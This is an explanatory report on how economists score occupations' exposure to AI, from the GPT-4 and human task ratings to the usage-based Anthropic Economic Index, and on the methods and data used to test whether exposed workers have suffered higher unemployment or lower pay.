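# AI exposure, unemployment and pay among knowledge workers and other workers

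## The basic concepts: tasks, exposure, unemployment and pay

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Such programs draft text, write code and summarise documents, which is a large part of what many office workers do. Economists have since been studying whether people in the occupations most exposed to AI have fared worse than other workers in unemployment or pay. An occupation's AI exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up its tasks, or already does. Most highly exposed workers are knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information.

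### Tasks, exposure, adoption and displacement

Research on exposure treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal searches case law, drafts filings and sits in on client meetings, and a language model may do the first two well but be no use in the third. For the United States, the task lists come from O*NET, a Department of Labor database. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each for a single occupation. O*NET labels a task "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and 3.0 on importance. Researchers judge whether AI could do each task, or look up whether people already use AI for it, and average the answers into a score for the occupation.

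In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) sorted the US labour force by such a score. The top group, where AI could speed up at least three-quarters of the tasks, makes up only 4% of the labour force. It includes software developers and writers, but also bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks and data entry keyers. Another 19%, including secretaries, accountants and customer service representatives, work in occupations with between half and three-quarters of their tasks exposed. The bottom group, 34% of the labour force, includes cashiers, cooks, janitors and construction labourers. The remaining 43% include teachers, nurses, truck drivers and chief executives. "Exposed" workers therefore include both well-paid professionals and modestly paid clerks, whose prospects may differ a good deal.

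A high exposure score describes only the tasks in a job. An AI system that can match invoices to payments makes accounts clerks exposed, even if their employer doesn't use it. Adoption begins when the firm or the clerks start using the system. Displacement is the loss of work that people used to do, and it varies in degree. The clerks may stop matching invoices and chase late payers instead, the firm may leave a vacancy unfilled, or it may lay someone off. Exposure, according to *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), "is neither adoption nor an employment outcome." A column from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, goes further and calls exposure scores conjecture. That seems fair for scores based on judgments of what AI could do, but harsh for scores based on records of use.

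Exposure and adoption do not always match in practice. Ahn and Carollo measured adoption by the share of job advertisements in an industry that mention AI or machine-learning skills, then grouped workers by both exposure and adoption. About 27% of the labour force, including hospital nurses and construction managers, had high exposure but worked in industries with low adoption. Another 6%, such as power-line installers at electric utilities, had low exposure but worked in industries with high adoption. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, scores exposure by occupation and measures displacement separately, using a survey question on whether technology has removed some of a worker's tasks.

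The amount of use also limits how much displacement we could expect to see so far. Employed US adults spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026 and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, according to survey estimates cited in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, about 2% of jobs would have been lost, and a loss of that size spread over the whole economy is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

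### How hiring and job loss produce the unemployment rate

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for a job at least once in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count as unemployed even if they haven't looked for work. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which is employed and unemployed people combined.

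People can leave the unemployment count without recovering the job or pay they lost. One hour of paid work in the week counts as employment, so a laid-off analyst who picks up a bar shift is no longer counted as unemployed. People who give up looking for work also leave the count. In November 2026 the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) attributed the fall to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000.

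Two flows drive the rate. Each month a fraction *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs (the separation rate), and a fraction *f* of unemployed people start one (the job-finding rate). When unemployment is neither rising nor falling, the flows must balance. With U people unemployed and E employed, the economist Mankiw writes this balance in a standard textbook as fU = sE. Dividing both sides by the labour force gives fu = s(1 − u), where *u* is the unemployment rate, and solving for *u* gives:

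u = s / (s + f)

Suppose 1% of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month (the separation rate) and 25% of unemployed people find one (the job-finding rate). Unemployment settles at 0.01 / 0.26, or about 3.8%. If employers then hire more slowly, so that the job-finding rate drops to 22% while the separation rate stays at 1%, unemployment settles at 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%. In a labour force of one million, about 5,000 more people are out of work, though firms have laid off no more people than before. The average search lengthens from 4 months to about 4.5. With the job-finding rate still at 25%, the separation rate would have to go up by about a seventh, from 1% to 1.14%, to cause the same rise in unemployment. When hiring slows, about four-fifths of the rise happens within six months.

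The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that nobody enters or leaves the labour force and that all workers are alike. Even so, Shimer (2005), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, found a correlation of 0.99 between s / (s + f) and the actual US unemployment rate in monthly data from 1948 to 2004. In the published version, Shimer (2012) attributed three-quarters of the movements in US unemployment since 1948 to job finding and one-quarter to job loss. Economists looking for AI's effects therefore have good reason to watch hiring at least as closely as layoffs.

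The most exposed workers have had lower unemployment than the least exposed because they lose jobs less often, even though they are slower to find new ones. In Ahn and Carollo's averages for January 2012 to May 2026, the least exposed group lost jobs at a rate of 2.0% a month and found them at 27.7%, while the most exposed group lost jobs at 0.8% and found them at 24.4%. From these rates, the formula gives unemployment of 6.7% for the least exposed group and 3.2% for the most exposed, compared with actual averages of 7.6% and 3.7%. Its estimates are too low for both groups, probably in part because it ignores people who join the labour force without a job, but it correctly gives the most exposed group the lower rate.

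### What the data sources record

Of the usual sources, only the CPS covers people who do not appear in any employer's or agency's records. Interviewers ask about job search as well as work, so researchers can follow both flows. But the sample quickly becomes small when researchers divide it by detailed occupation and age, and the Bureau publishes figures for specific occupations only once a year. The CPS has no data for October 2025 because a federal government shutdown stopped the interviews.

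Unemployment insurance claims, the applications for benefits that laid-off workers file with state agencies, arrive weekly and cover every filer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* list who is left out: the self-employed, new entrants to the labour force, workers fired for misconduct, people who have used up their benefits, and those who never apply. In the decade to 2015, only about a third of unemployed Americans received regular benefits. Each new claim also marks a job loss, so new claims track *s* but provide little information about *f*, since an employer who stops recruiting generates no claims.

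Payroll records show who is on an employer's staff each month, with each worker's age and wage. Researchers usually get these records from firms that process pay for other employers, and the records cover far more workers than a household survey does. But they don't show whether a worker who leaves the payroll has become unemployed, retired or joined a competitor. The processor's clients may also differ from employers in general.

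Online job postings show what employers want in each occupation before anyone starts work. They do not show whether the employer hired anyone, and they miss jobs filled without advertising. The government's survey of job openings reports vacancies only by industry, so Ahn and Carollo used the mix of postings in each industry to divide its vacancies among occupations. They also warn that postings can mislead as a measure of AI adoption, because some carry a notice that the employer may use AI to review applications, and a database can wrongly record that notice as a skill requirement.

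Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, gives yearly headcounts and wages for detailed occupations. Meng and Chen could use it to compare 686 occupations. Each release pools three years of responses, so sudden changes show up late and smoothed out, and the figures do not separate workers by age.

CPS pay data cover only people with jobs, because interviewers do not ask unemployed people what they earned before. Average pay can therefore rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. In an invented occupation with eight senior workers on $2,000 a week and two juniors on $1,000, average pay is $1,800. If the employers let both juniors go, the average rises 11% to $2,000, even though nobody got a raise. One remedy is to track the same people over time. Ahn and Carollo measure the change in each worker's hourly earnings over 12 months, though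 this leaves out anyone who was out of work at the start or end. Inflation also matters. Hourly wages in the United States grew 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less. Comparing two groups of workers mostly cancels out inflation, so it can show one group's pay rising relative to the other's even when both groups' pay buys less.

### People with no previous occupation

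The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, so new entrants, who are looking for their first job, have no occupation. According to the Bureau's *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment* (2026), there were 778,000 new entrants in October 2026, or 11.1% of the unemployed. They count towards the national unemployment rate but not towards any occupation's rate, so comparisons by exposure leave them out. For example, a graduate who looks for a first job as a programmer and cannot find one does not raise the measured unemployment of software developers. This is a problem because a slowdown in hiring ought to affect people without experience early.

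About 10% of the unemployed people in Ahn and Carollo's data lacked a usable occupation. Ahn and Carollo cut this to about 5% by using answers from the same people's other interviews. Nearly all of those who remained were new entrants, and they gave each of them the average exposure score of demographically similar people with very little recent work. Unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026, and people without scores of their own accounted for about 0.2 points of that. Ahn and Carollo report that their conclusions hold with or without this group, but a comparison that omits it leaves out more than a quarter of the rise.

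### Comparing changes between groups

Unemployment levels are weak evidence of AI's effects. In March 2026 the rate was 2.5% among people in management and professional occupations and 5.4% in service occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026). A year earlier the rates were 2.3% and 5.5%. Service workers change jobs more often than managers and professionals, and did so long before ChatGPT.

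Economists compare changes in unemployment rather than levels. In a made-up example, unemployment after ChatGPT's release rises from 3.0% to 3.6% among exposed workers, an increase of 0.6 percentage points, and from 5.0% to 5.4% among unexposed workers, an increase of 0.4 points. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated AI effect of 0.2 points. This estimate relies on the assumption that, without AI, the exposed group's rate would also have risen by 0.4 points, to 3.4%.

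This works only under certain assumptions, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) set out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* The main one, parallel trends, is that without the event the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The event must also have no effect before it happens, and what happens to one group must not affect the other.

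The parallel trends assumption is doubtful here. Ahn and Carollo note that unemployment in low-exposure occupations responds more strongly to the business cycle. If a mild slowdown alone would have added 0.4 points to the unexposed rate but only 0.2 to the exposed rate, then AI accounts for 0.4 points of the exposed rate's rise in the invented example, twice the estimate. The result also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rate. The exposed rate's rise from 3.0% to 3.6% is an increase of a fifth, while the unexposed rate's rise from 5.0% to 5.4% is an increase of less than a tenth, so the gap is much wider in proportional terms.

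Researchers check the assumption with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups for each month or quarter before and after the event, relative to a base period. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that if trends are parallel, the estimates from before the event should be zero. A divergence that begins before the event is a pre-trend. In the example, the exposed rate started 2.0 points below the unexposed rate and ended 1.8 points below it. If the gap had already been closing by 0.1 points a year before November 2022, and the comparison spans two years, that trend accounts for the entire 0.2-point change.

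A flat line before the event is less reassuring than it looks. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for pre-trends often have low power, so they miss real divergences when the data are noisy, and that going ahead only when the test finds no divergence itself distorts the results. As an alternative, they describe assuming that any divergence after the event is no larger than the largest one before it, and reporting the range of effects that remains possible.

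Subtraction also removes any effect that is the same in both groups. Suppose AI had caused all of the rise in the example, including the 0.4 points among unexposed workers, perhaps because office workers worried about their jobs spent less in restaurants and shops. The estimate would still be 0.2. Movement between the groups can instead make the effect look larger. Meng and Chen point out that displaced workers who take jobs in less exposed occupations can increase the measured relative decline. If 100 office workers lose their jobs and all take warehouse jobs, employment falls by 100 in one group and rises by 100 in the other. The comparison shows a gap of 200 jobs, although total employment has not changed.

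## Scores built from what AI could do

To compare exposed workers with unexposed ones, economists need a score for every occupation. The scores they use most come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and they first released the ratings in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records, still used them as a main measure in August 2026. These capability scores record a judgment of what AI could do for each task, whereas usage scores record what people already do with it.

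### The time-halving test

For each task, a rater had to decide whether a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would neither notice nor care that AI had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the usual software. The imagined model could take in about 2,000 words of text, and it knew nothing from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Each task then got one of four labels:

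- E0, no exposure. A chatbot cannot halve the time. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as in-person demonstrations, belong here, and so does repairing products that fail an inspection.
- E1, direct exposure. A chatbot alone can halve the time. Drafting, editing and translating text, writing code and summarising medium-length documents are typical.
- E2, exposure through added software. A chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but it is "easy to imagine" software built on it that could. One example in the rating guide is an allergist prescribing medication: the model can suggest a diagnosis and write up the notes, but a doctor still has to decide.
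- E3, exposure through images. The task becomes much quicker once the system can also view and create images, for instance to read text from scanned pages.

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 throughout their analysis, so E2 below covers both. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but set it fairly high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than rated.

GPT-4 rated 13.5% of tasks E1 and 41.4% E2 or E3 (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). Most of the exposure in these scores therefore depended on software that raters in 2023 had to imagine. Some of that software is now ordinary. In their 2026 rating guide, Mouchel and colleagues assume a chatbot that can browse the web and work in office software without custom additions.

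### Who did the rating

People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. The version of O*NET used in the study had 19,265 tasks, most of them linked to one or more of about 2,000 broader "detailed work activities" that different occupations share. The human raters labelled all of the activities and some of the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models did the rest. The authors concede that these raters knew language models well but were unfamiliar with many of the occupations.

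The raters also mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. O*NET uses the same activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and for an online merchant who emails confirmations, so a single label cannot be right for both. GPT-4 didn't have this problem because it rated each task together with its occupation. But the authors had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers came closer to a sample of human labels, which partly explains its agreement with people.

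Even so, the agreement on individual tasks is modest. People and GPT-4 gave the same answer on whether a task is E1 for 80.8% of tasks. But people put about 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, and labelling at random at those rates would produce agreement on about 75% of tasks. The published figures imply that GPT-4 agreed on only about a third of the tasks that people put in E1. Agreement was better on whether a task had any exposure (E1 or E2), with a correlation of 0.65, against 0.22 for E1 alone. Scores for whole occupations agree more closely, probably because averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the errors.

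Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results. Later employment studies, including the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, have mostly used GPT-4's ratings. Other AI models give ratings that differ from both.

### From tasks to an occupation

Each occupation gets three scores, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts. Alpha counts E1 tasks and ignores E2. Zeta counts both in full. Beta counts an E2 task as half, on the reasoning that someone still has to pay to build and install the software. If the weights on an occupation's tasks add up to 1, then:

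α = weight on E1 tasks

β = α + 0.5 × weight on E2 tasks

ζ = α + weight on E2 tasks

Beta is therefore always halfway between alpha and zeta. Take an invented grants officer at a charity, whose working time divides among four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Label | Adds to alpha | Adds to beta | Adds to zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports to funders | 0.4 | E1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
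| Answer funders' questions from the charity's own records | 0.3 | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Visit projects | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translate applicants' summaries | 0.1 | E1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Eloundou and colleagues did not have time shares. For most of their occupation scores, they gave each core O*NET task twice the weight of each supplemental one. If the officer's first three tasks are core and the translation is supplemental, the core tasks get a weight of 2/7 each and the translation gets 1/7, and beta falls from 0.65 to 0.57. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by estimated time shares, which two of them had derived from workers' survey answers on how often they do each task.

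The choice of weights seems to matter little across all occupations, since Eloundou and colleagues got much the same results when they also tried O*NET's ratings of each task's importance. It can matter a good deal for a single occupation, though. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which the authors attribute to ignoring how important each task is. Without those ratings, keeping records presumably counts about as much as cutting hair.

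Researchers then have to match the scores to workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted the occupation codes to the older classification in their payroll data and split occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. This grouping uses only the ranking of the scores, so a study can be sound even if a beta of 0.65 has no clear meaning by itself.

### Beta is not the share of a job that AI will automate

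The grants officer's beta of 65% is a score for how exposed the job is to AI, not a forecast that AI will do 65% of it. Suppose the officer works 40 hours a week. The E1 tasks take 20 of those hours, and if the ratings are right, a chatbot could save at least 10. The E2 task takes 12 hours, and the right software could save at least 6 more. The ratings therefore imply savings of at least 25% of the week with a chatbot alone and at least 40% with added software. These figures differ from beta because beta gives a task full credit if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and half credit if that would need extra software. The half credit is a convention, and changing it changes how many workers count as exposed.

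The ratings also do not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, so they do not show whether the officer would write more reports or the charity would employ fewer officers. Mouchel and colleagues likewise warn that their index does not measure the share of an occupation that AI will automate.

Workers have saved much less time than the scores imply they could. Average alpha across occupations is 0.14. If E1 tasks took up 14% of the average worker's time, using a chatbot on all of them would save at least 7% of hours. US workers report saving between 1.4% and 2.2%. The comparison is rough because this alpha is averaged over occupations rather than workers, but it suggests that people use AI for only part of the work that even the narrowest score counts as exposed.

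Eloundou and colleagues also made a separate score for automation. GPT-4 rated how much of each task a language model could do by itself, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.94 between this score and beta across tasks. The tasks AI can speed up may mostly be the ones it can take over, or GPT-4's ratings may not have separated the two questions well.

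### The most and least exposed occupations

The human raters gave the highest betas to survey researchers (84%), writers and authors (83%), interpreters and translators (82%) and public relations specialists (81%). GPT-4 rated mathematicians highest at 100%, followed by blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. The two top-five lists share no occupations, but nearly all the jobs on them consist mainly of handling text, code or numbers.

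At the other end, 34 occupations had no exposed task on any of the measures. They include dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons, roofers' helpers, meat packers, motorcycle mechanics and professional athletes.

The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the measure. In the human ratings, only 3% of US workers are in occupations where a chatbot alone would speed up more than half the tasks. Counting E2 tasks in full raises this to 49%, and beta, the compromise, gives 19%. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 gives 1.8% for the lowest measure and just over 46% for the highest.

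Exposure rises with pay. Mouchel and colleagues calculate an average beta of 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of US workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth. Exposure also rises with education, except at the highest level. In the human ratings, average beta is 0.10 for occupations that need no formal qualification, 0.20 for those that need a high school diploma, 0.47 for a bachelor's degree and 0.41 for a doctorate or professional degree.

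The small group of occupations that need some college but no degree is an exception to this pattern. These occupations employ about 2.9 million people, and their median pay of about $41,000 is lower than that of occupations needing only a high school diploma. Yet their average beta, based on GPT-4's ratings, is 0.53, slightly above the 0.51 for occupations that need a bachelor's degree.

### Earlier scores

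Researchers were scoring occupations for automation well before ChatGPT, using quite different inputs. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. They labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, fitted a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET variables, and used it to score every occupation. The variables represent three things they thought computers did badly: perception and manipulation, such as working with the fingers or in awkward positions; creative intelligence; and social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for people. An occupation that needs little of any of these gets a high probability. Each score is for a whole occupation, whereas beta is an average over tasks, and all the scores depend on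 the 70 hand labels.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked online crowd workers to rate O*NET's work activities for "suitability for machine learning". The raters used 23 criteria, including whether a computer can read the output, whether the work follows rules, whether data exist to learn from and how serious a mistake would be. The average scores for occupations run only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a small change in the ratings can move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking. Rock later co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, which borrows the approach of rating tasks against a fixed list of criteria.

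Webb (2020) used patents instead of raters. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A patent for diagnosing a disease, for example, would raise the score of occupations whose tasks include diagnosing patients. The method doesn't rely on raters' opinions, but it detects only what inventors choose to patent. Steele and Cruz point out that relying on patents favours hardware, and that many products built on language models are hard to patent.

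Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) worked from abilities rather than tasks. Their AI Occupational Exposure index starts with ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, such as reading comprehension, translation, and image and speech recognition. They asked 2,000 online workers, 200 for each application, whether that application could be used for each of 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average across its abilities, with more weight on those that matter most in the job. The index is standardized, so the average occupation scores 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The scores are not shares of tasks or probabilities.

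Steele and Cruz compared these scores with each other and with median salaries. They used Eloundou and colleagues' automation score rather than beta.

| Score | Two highest-ranked occupations | Relationship with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter | Strongly negative |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Mechanical drafter, mortician | None |
| Webb | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician | Positive |
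| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner | Positive, and the strongest |
| Eloundou and colleagues (automation) | Telephone operator, telemarketer | Positive |

### Why the scores moved from manual work to desk work

Frey and Osborne used dishwashers and public relations specialists to illustrate their argument. They expected computers to threaten dishwashers more because dishwashing needs little social intelligence. Ten years later the order had reversed. Dishwashers had no exposed tasks, and human raters gave public relations specialists a beta of 81%.

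The earlier view had good support at the time. Economists since the early 2000s had argued that computers replace routine tasks, which people can write down as rules, and make workers better at non-routine ones such as analysis. Many routine jobs were in factories and back offices, and paid less than professional work. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne went further and expected machine learning to reach a lot of non-routine work, including some knowledge work, but they judged that creative and social tasks would stay out of reach for a decade or two. They thought creative work would be hard to automate because nobody could state human values clearly enough to program them. For social tasks, they noted that chat programs had consistently failed to pass for human in an annual competition.

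Language models got round the first problem by learning from huge amounts of human writing, so nobody had to spell out what makes a good paragraph. Much of the work that Frey and Osborne thought safe involves reading and writing, and it became exposed once models could write well. In the human ratings, programming and writing are the skills most strongly associated with a high beta. Manual work fell to the bottom of the ranking because language models cannot do physical tasks. The scores therefore changed more because the technology changed than because earlier mistakes were corrected. Frey and Osborne were asking about computers and robots in general, whereas beta does not cover robots, so a job with a low beta may still be exposed to them.

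Felten, Raj and Seamans published their index before ChatGPT, but it already covered reading comprehension and translation. It gives high scores to workers who depend on verbal abilities, such as lawyers and educators. Webb's score also rises with pay, but for a different reason. It is based on patents, which relate more to the work of technicians and engineers than to that of writers. Suitability for machine learning falls in between, perhaps because raters gave lower scores to tasks in which mistakes have serious consequences, and such tasks are common in highly paid jobs.

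Routine office work scores high under both the old and the new approach. Steele and Cruz sorted occupations by type of work and found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities are highest for hands-on and routine office jobs, while the automation score from Eloundou and colleagues is highest for routine office, business and creative jobs. Clerks and telemarketers were at risk from earlier software and are now also exposed to language models. Writers and analysts became exposed more recently.

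The newer scores are also correlated with physical working conditions. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) built an index of how repetitive, dirty and hazardous the work is in 754 US occupations. Occupations one standard deviation higher on beta scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on this index. A comparison of high-beta and low-beta workers is therefore largely a comparison of desk jobs and manual ones.

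### How closely the capability scores agree

The three oldest scores in the table barely agree with each other or with the later ones. Among scores based on judgments of what AI can do, those of Eloundou and colleagues and of Felten, Raj and Seamans agree most closely. Yu found a correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4's beta and the 2021 Felten index across 780 occupations, and of 0.85 between their rankings.

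The high correlation between the two scores is reassuring because their methods are so different. GPT-4 rated thousands of tasks for one, and online workers rated 52 abilities for the other. But Yu notes that both use O*NET's descriptions of occupations, so they are not independent. The correlation could also come mainly from both scores putting office jobs above manual ones, so it is weaker evidence that they would rank office jobs such as accountant and paralegal in the same order.

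Eloundou and colleagues mostly found no correlation between their scores and the Felten index, which seems to contradict Yu. But they used the 2018 version of the index and put it in a regression with the other earlier scores, so their result means that the index mostly added nothing once those other scores were known. Together, the earlier scores explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the new ones.

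The two scores can also give different results. When Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and pay, and compared occupations within the same broad family, the link between beta and working conditions shrank until it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The link with the Felten index also shrank but remained clearly negative.

Few studies have tested whether any of these scores predicts what employers do. Steele and Cruz cite a 2022 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, who tested three of them on US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. The Felten index was somewhat better than Webb's score or suitability for machine learning at predicting which firms would advertise more AI-related jobs. The data end four years before ChatGPT, so the study covers demand for people who build AI much better than the effect of language models on everyone else.

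## Scores built from what people use AI for

The capability scores behind most employment studies date from 2023 and stay the same until someone rates the tasks again. Usage scores are built from AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do, which researchers first have to sort by O*NET task or work activity. Some records are chats with a chatbot. Others come through a programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to a model, for example when a shop's website passes on a customer's question.

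### The Anthropic Economic Index

Since 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published figures on Claude's use in the Anthropic Economic Index. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), covered conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It left out business customers and all API traffic.

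Claude sorted the conversations through a privacy tool that shows researchers only totals. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, so the researchers arranged them in a tree that runs from broad headings to single tasks. Claude worked down the tree to find the one closest task for each of a million conversations. Allowing several tasks per conversation made little difference. A task counted as in use if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

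Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, and arts, design and media for another 10.3%. About 36% of occupations had recorded AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in three-quarters or more. Physical therapists had recorded use in a quarter of their tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

Claude also gave each conversation one of five labels, which Handa and colleagues grouped as automating or augmenting:

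- Automating: the user hands over the whole job ("format this document"), or pastes error messages back until the code works.
- Augmenting: the user refines a draft over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check finished work.

By this count, 57% of use was augmenting and 43% automating. The labels describe the chat, not what happens afterwards. Someone who asks for a complete draft and then rewrites it counts as automating, so Handa and colleagues think the true augmenting share may be higher. As a guide to employment, though, the augmenting share could be too high, because a manager who spends ten rounds refining a report with Claude counts as augmenting even if a junior analyst used to write that report.

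Later releases changed what the index measures. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) added business traffic through the API and comparisons between places. The January 2026 release, which used data from November 2025, sorted conversations into work, education and personal use (Anthropic, 2026), a distinction that any score meant for the labour market needs. In the full January report, augmenting use again made up more than half of Claude.ai conversations, while automating use dominated API traffic (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 the augmenting share rose slightly in both (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder reports that use also became less concentrated, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic in three months.

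The largest changes came in the June 2026 release, when Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and extended its analysis to Cowork and Claude Code, two products in which Claude can work through long jobs. People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. To produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session takes a single human prompt. A rise in automating use between releases can therefore come from changes in people's habits, the products covered or the sampling method.

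### Observed exposure

The index counts how much use each task gets. To get a score for each occupation, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined two of its datasets, from August and November 2025, with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They call the result observed exposure. It is the sum, over an occupation's tasks, of:

t × u × b × g

- *t* is the task's share of working time. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate these shares.
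- *u* is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related records, counting both Claude.ai and API use, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel and colleagues, who set the formula out, put this minimum at about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies roughly four million records in all.
- *b* is 1 if the task's beta is at least 0.5, which means that the 2023 ratings put it in E1 or E2, and 0 otherwise.
- *g* is the automation weight. It runs from 0.5, if all the use is augmenting, to 1, if all of it is automating.

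The automation weight depends on the mix of use:

g = 0.5 + 0.5 × (C × A + P) / (C + P)

Here *C* is the number of work-related Claude.ai conversations on the task, *A* is the automating share of Claude.ai use on the task, and *P* is the number of API records, all of which count as automating. For a task with 300 conversations, 40% of them automating, and 100 API records, the automating share is (120 + 100) / 400, or 0.55, and *g* is 0.775.

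The example of the invented grants officer shows how the score differs from beta. Suppose people fully automate the writing of reports to funders with Claude, answer funders' questions with its help, and hardly ever use it to translate applicants' summaries.

| Task | Share of time | Label | Recorded use | Adds to beta | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports to funders | 0.4 | E1 | Fully automating | 0.40 | 0.40 |
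| Answer funders' questions from the charity's own records | 0.3 | E2 | Augmenting only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Visit projects | 0.2 | E0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Translate applicants' summaries | 0.1 | E1 | Below the minimum | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The two totals differ only because of the unused translation task. Answering questions adds 0.15 to both. Beta halves the task's credit because it needs extra software, and observed exposure halves it because people and Claude do the task together. If charities had software that answered funders automatically through the API, the task would add 0.30 to observed exposure, raising the total to 0.70, which is higher than beta. Observed exposure can therefore be at most zeta, which counts E1 and E2 tasks in full and is 0.80 for this job.

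Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, including the minimum level of use and the extra weight given to use that automates work. They report that the ranking of occupations barely changes under the alternatives they tried. That is reassuring about the formula, but every alternative relies on the same Claude records, so the test can't show whether another company's records would give the same ranking.

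### The gap between capability and use

For computer and mathematical occupations, beta averages 94% and observed exposure 33%. Office and administrative occupations also have a high beta, at 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero because none of their tasks reaches the minimum. These occupations include cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

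The 33% counts augmenting use at half weight, so it is not the share of computing work for which people use Claude. The tasks with enough recorded use could take up anywhere from 33% to 66% of working time, which is still well short of 94%.

Some of the gap probably reflects work that AI still did poorly in 2025. Massenkoff and McCrory also point to legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output. Their example is authorising drug refills for pharmacies, which the 2023 ratings put in E1. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a model could speed up this task, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it.

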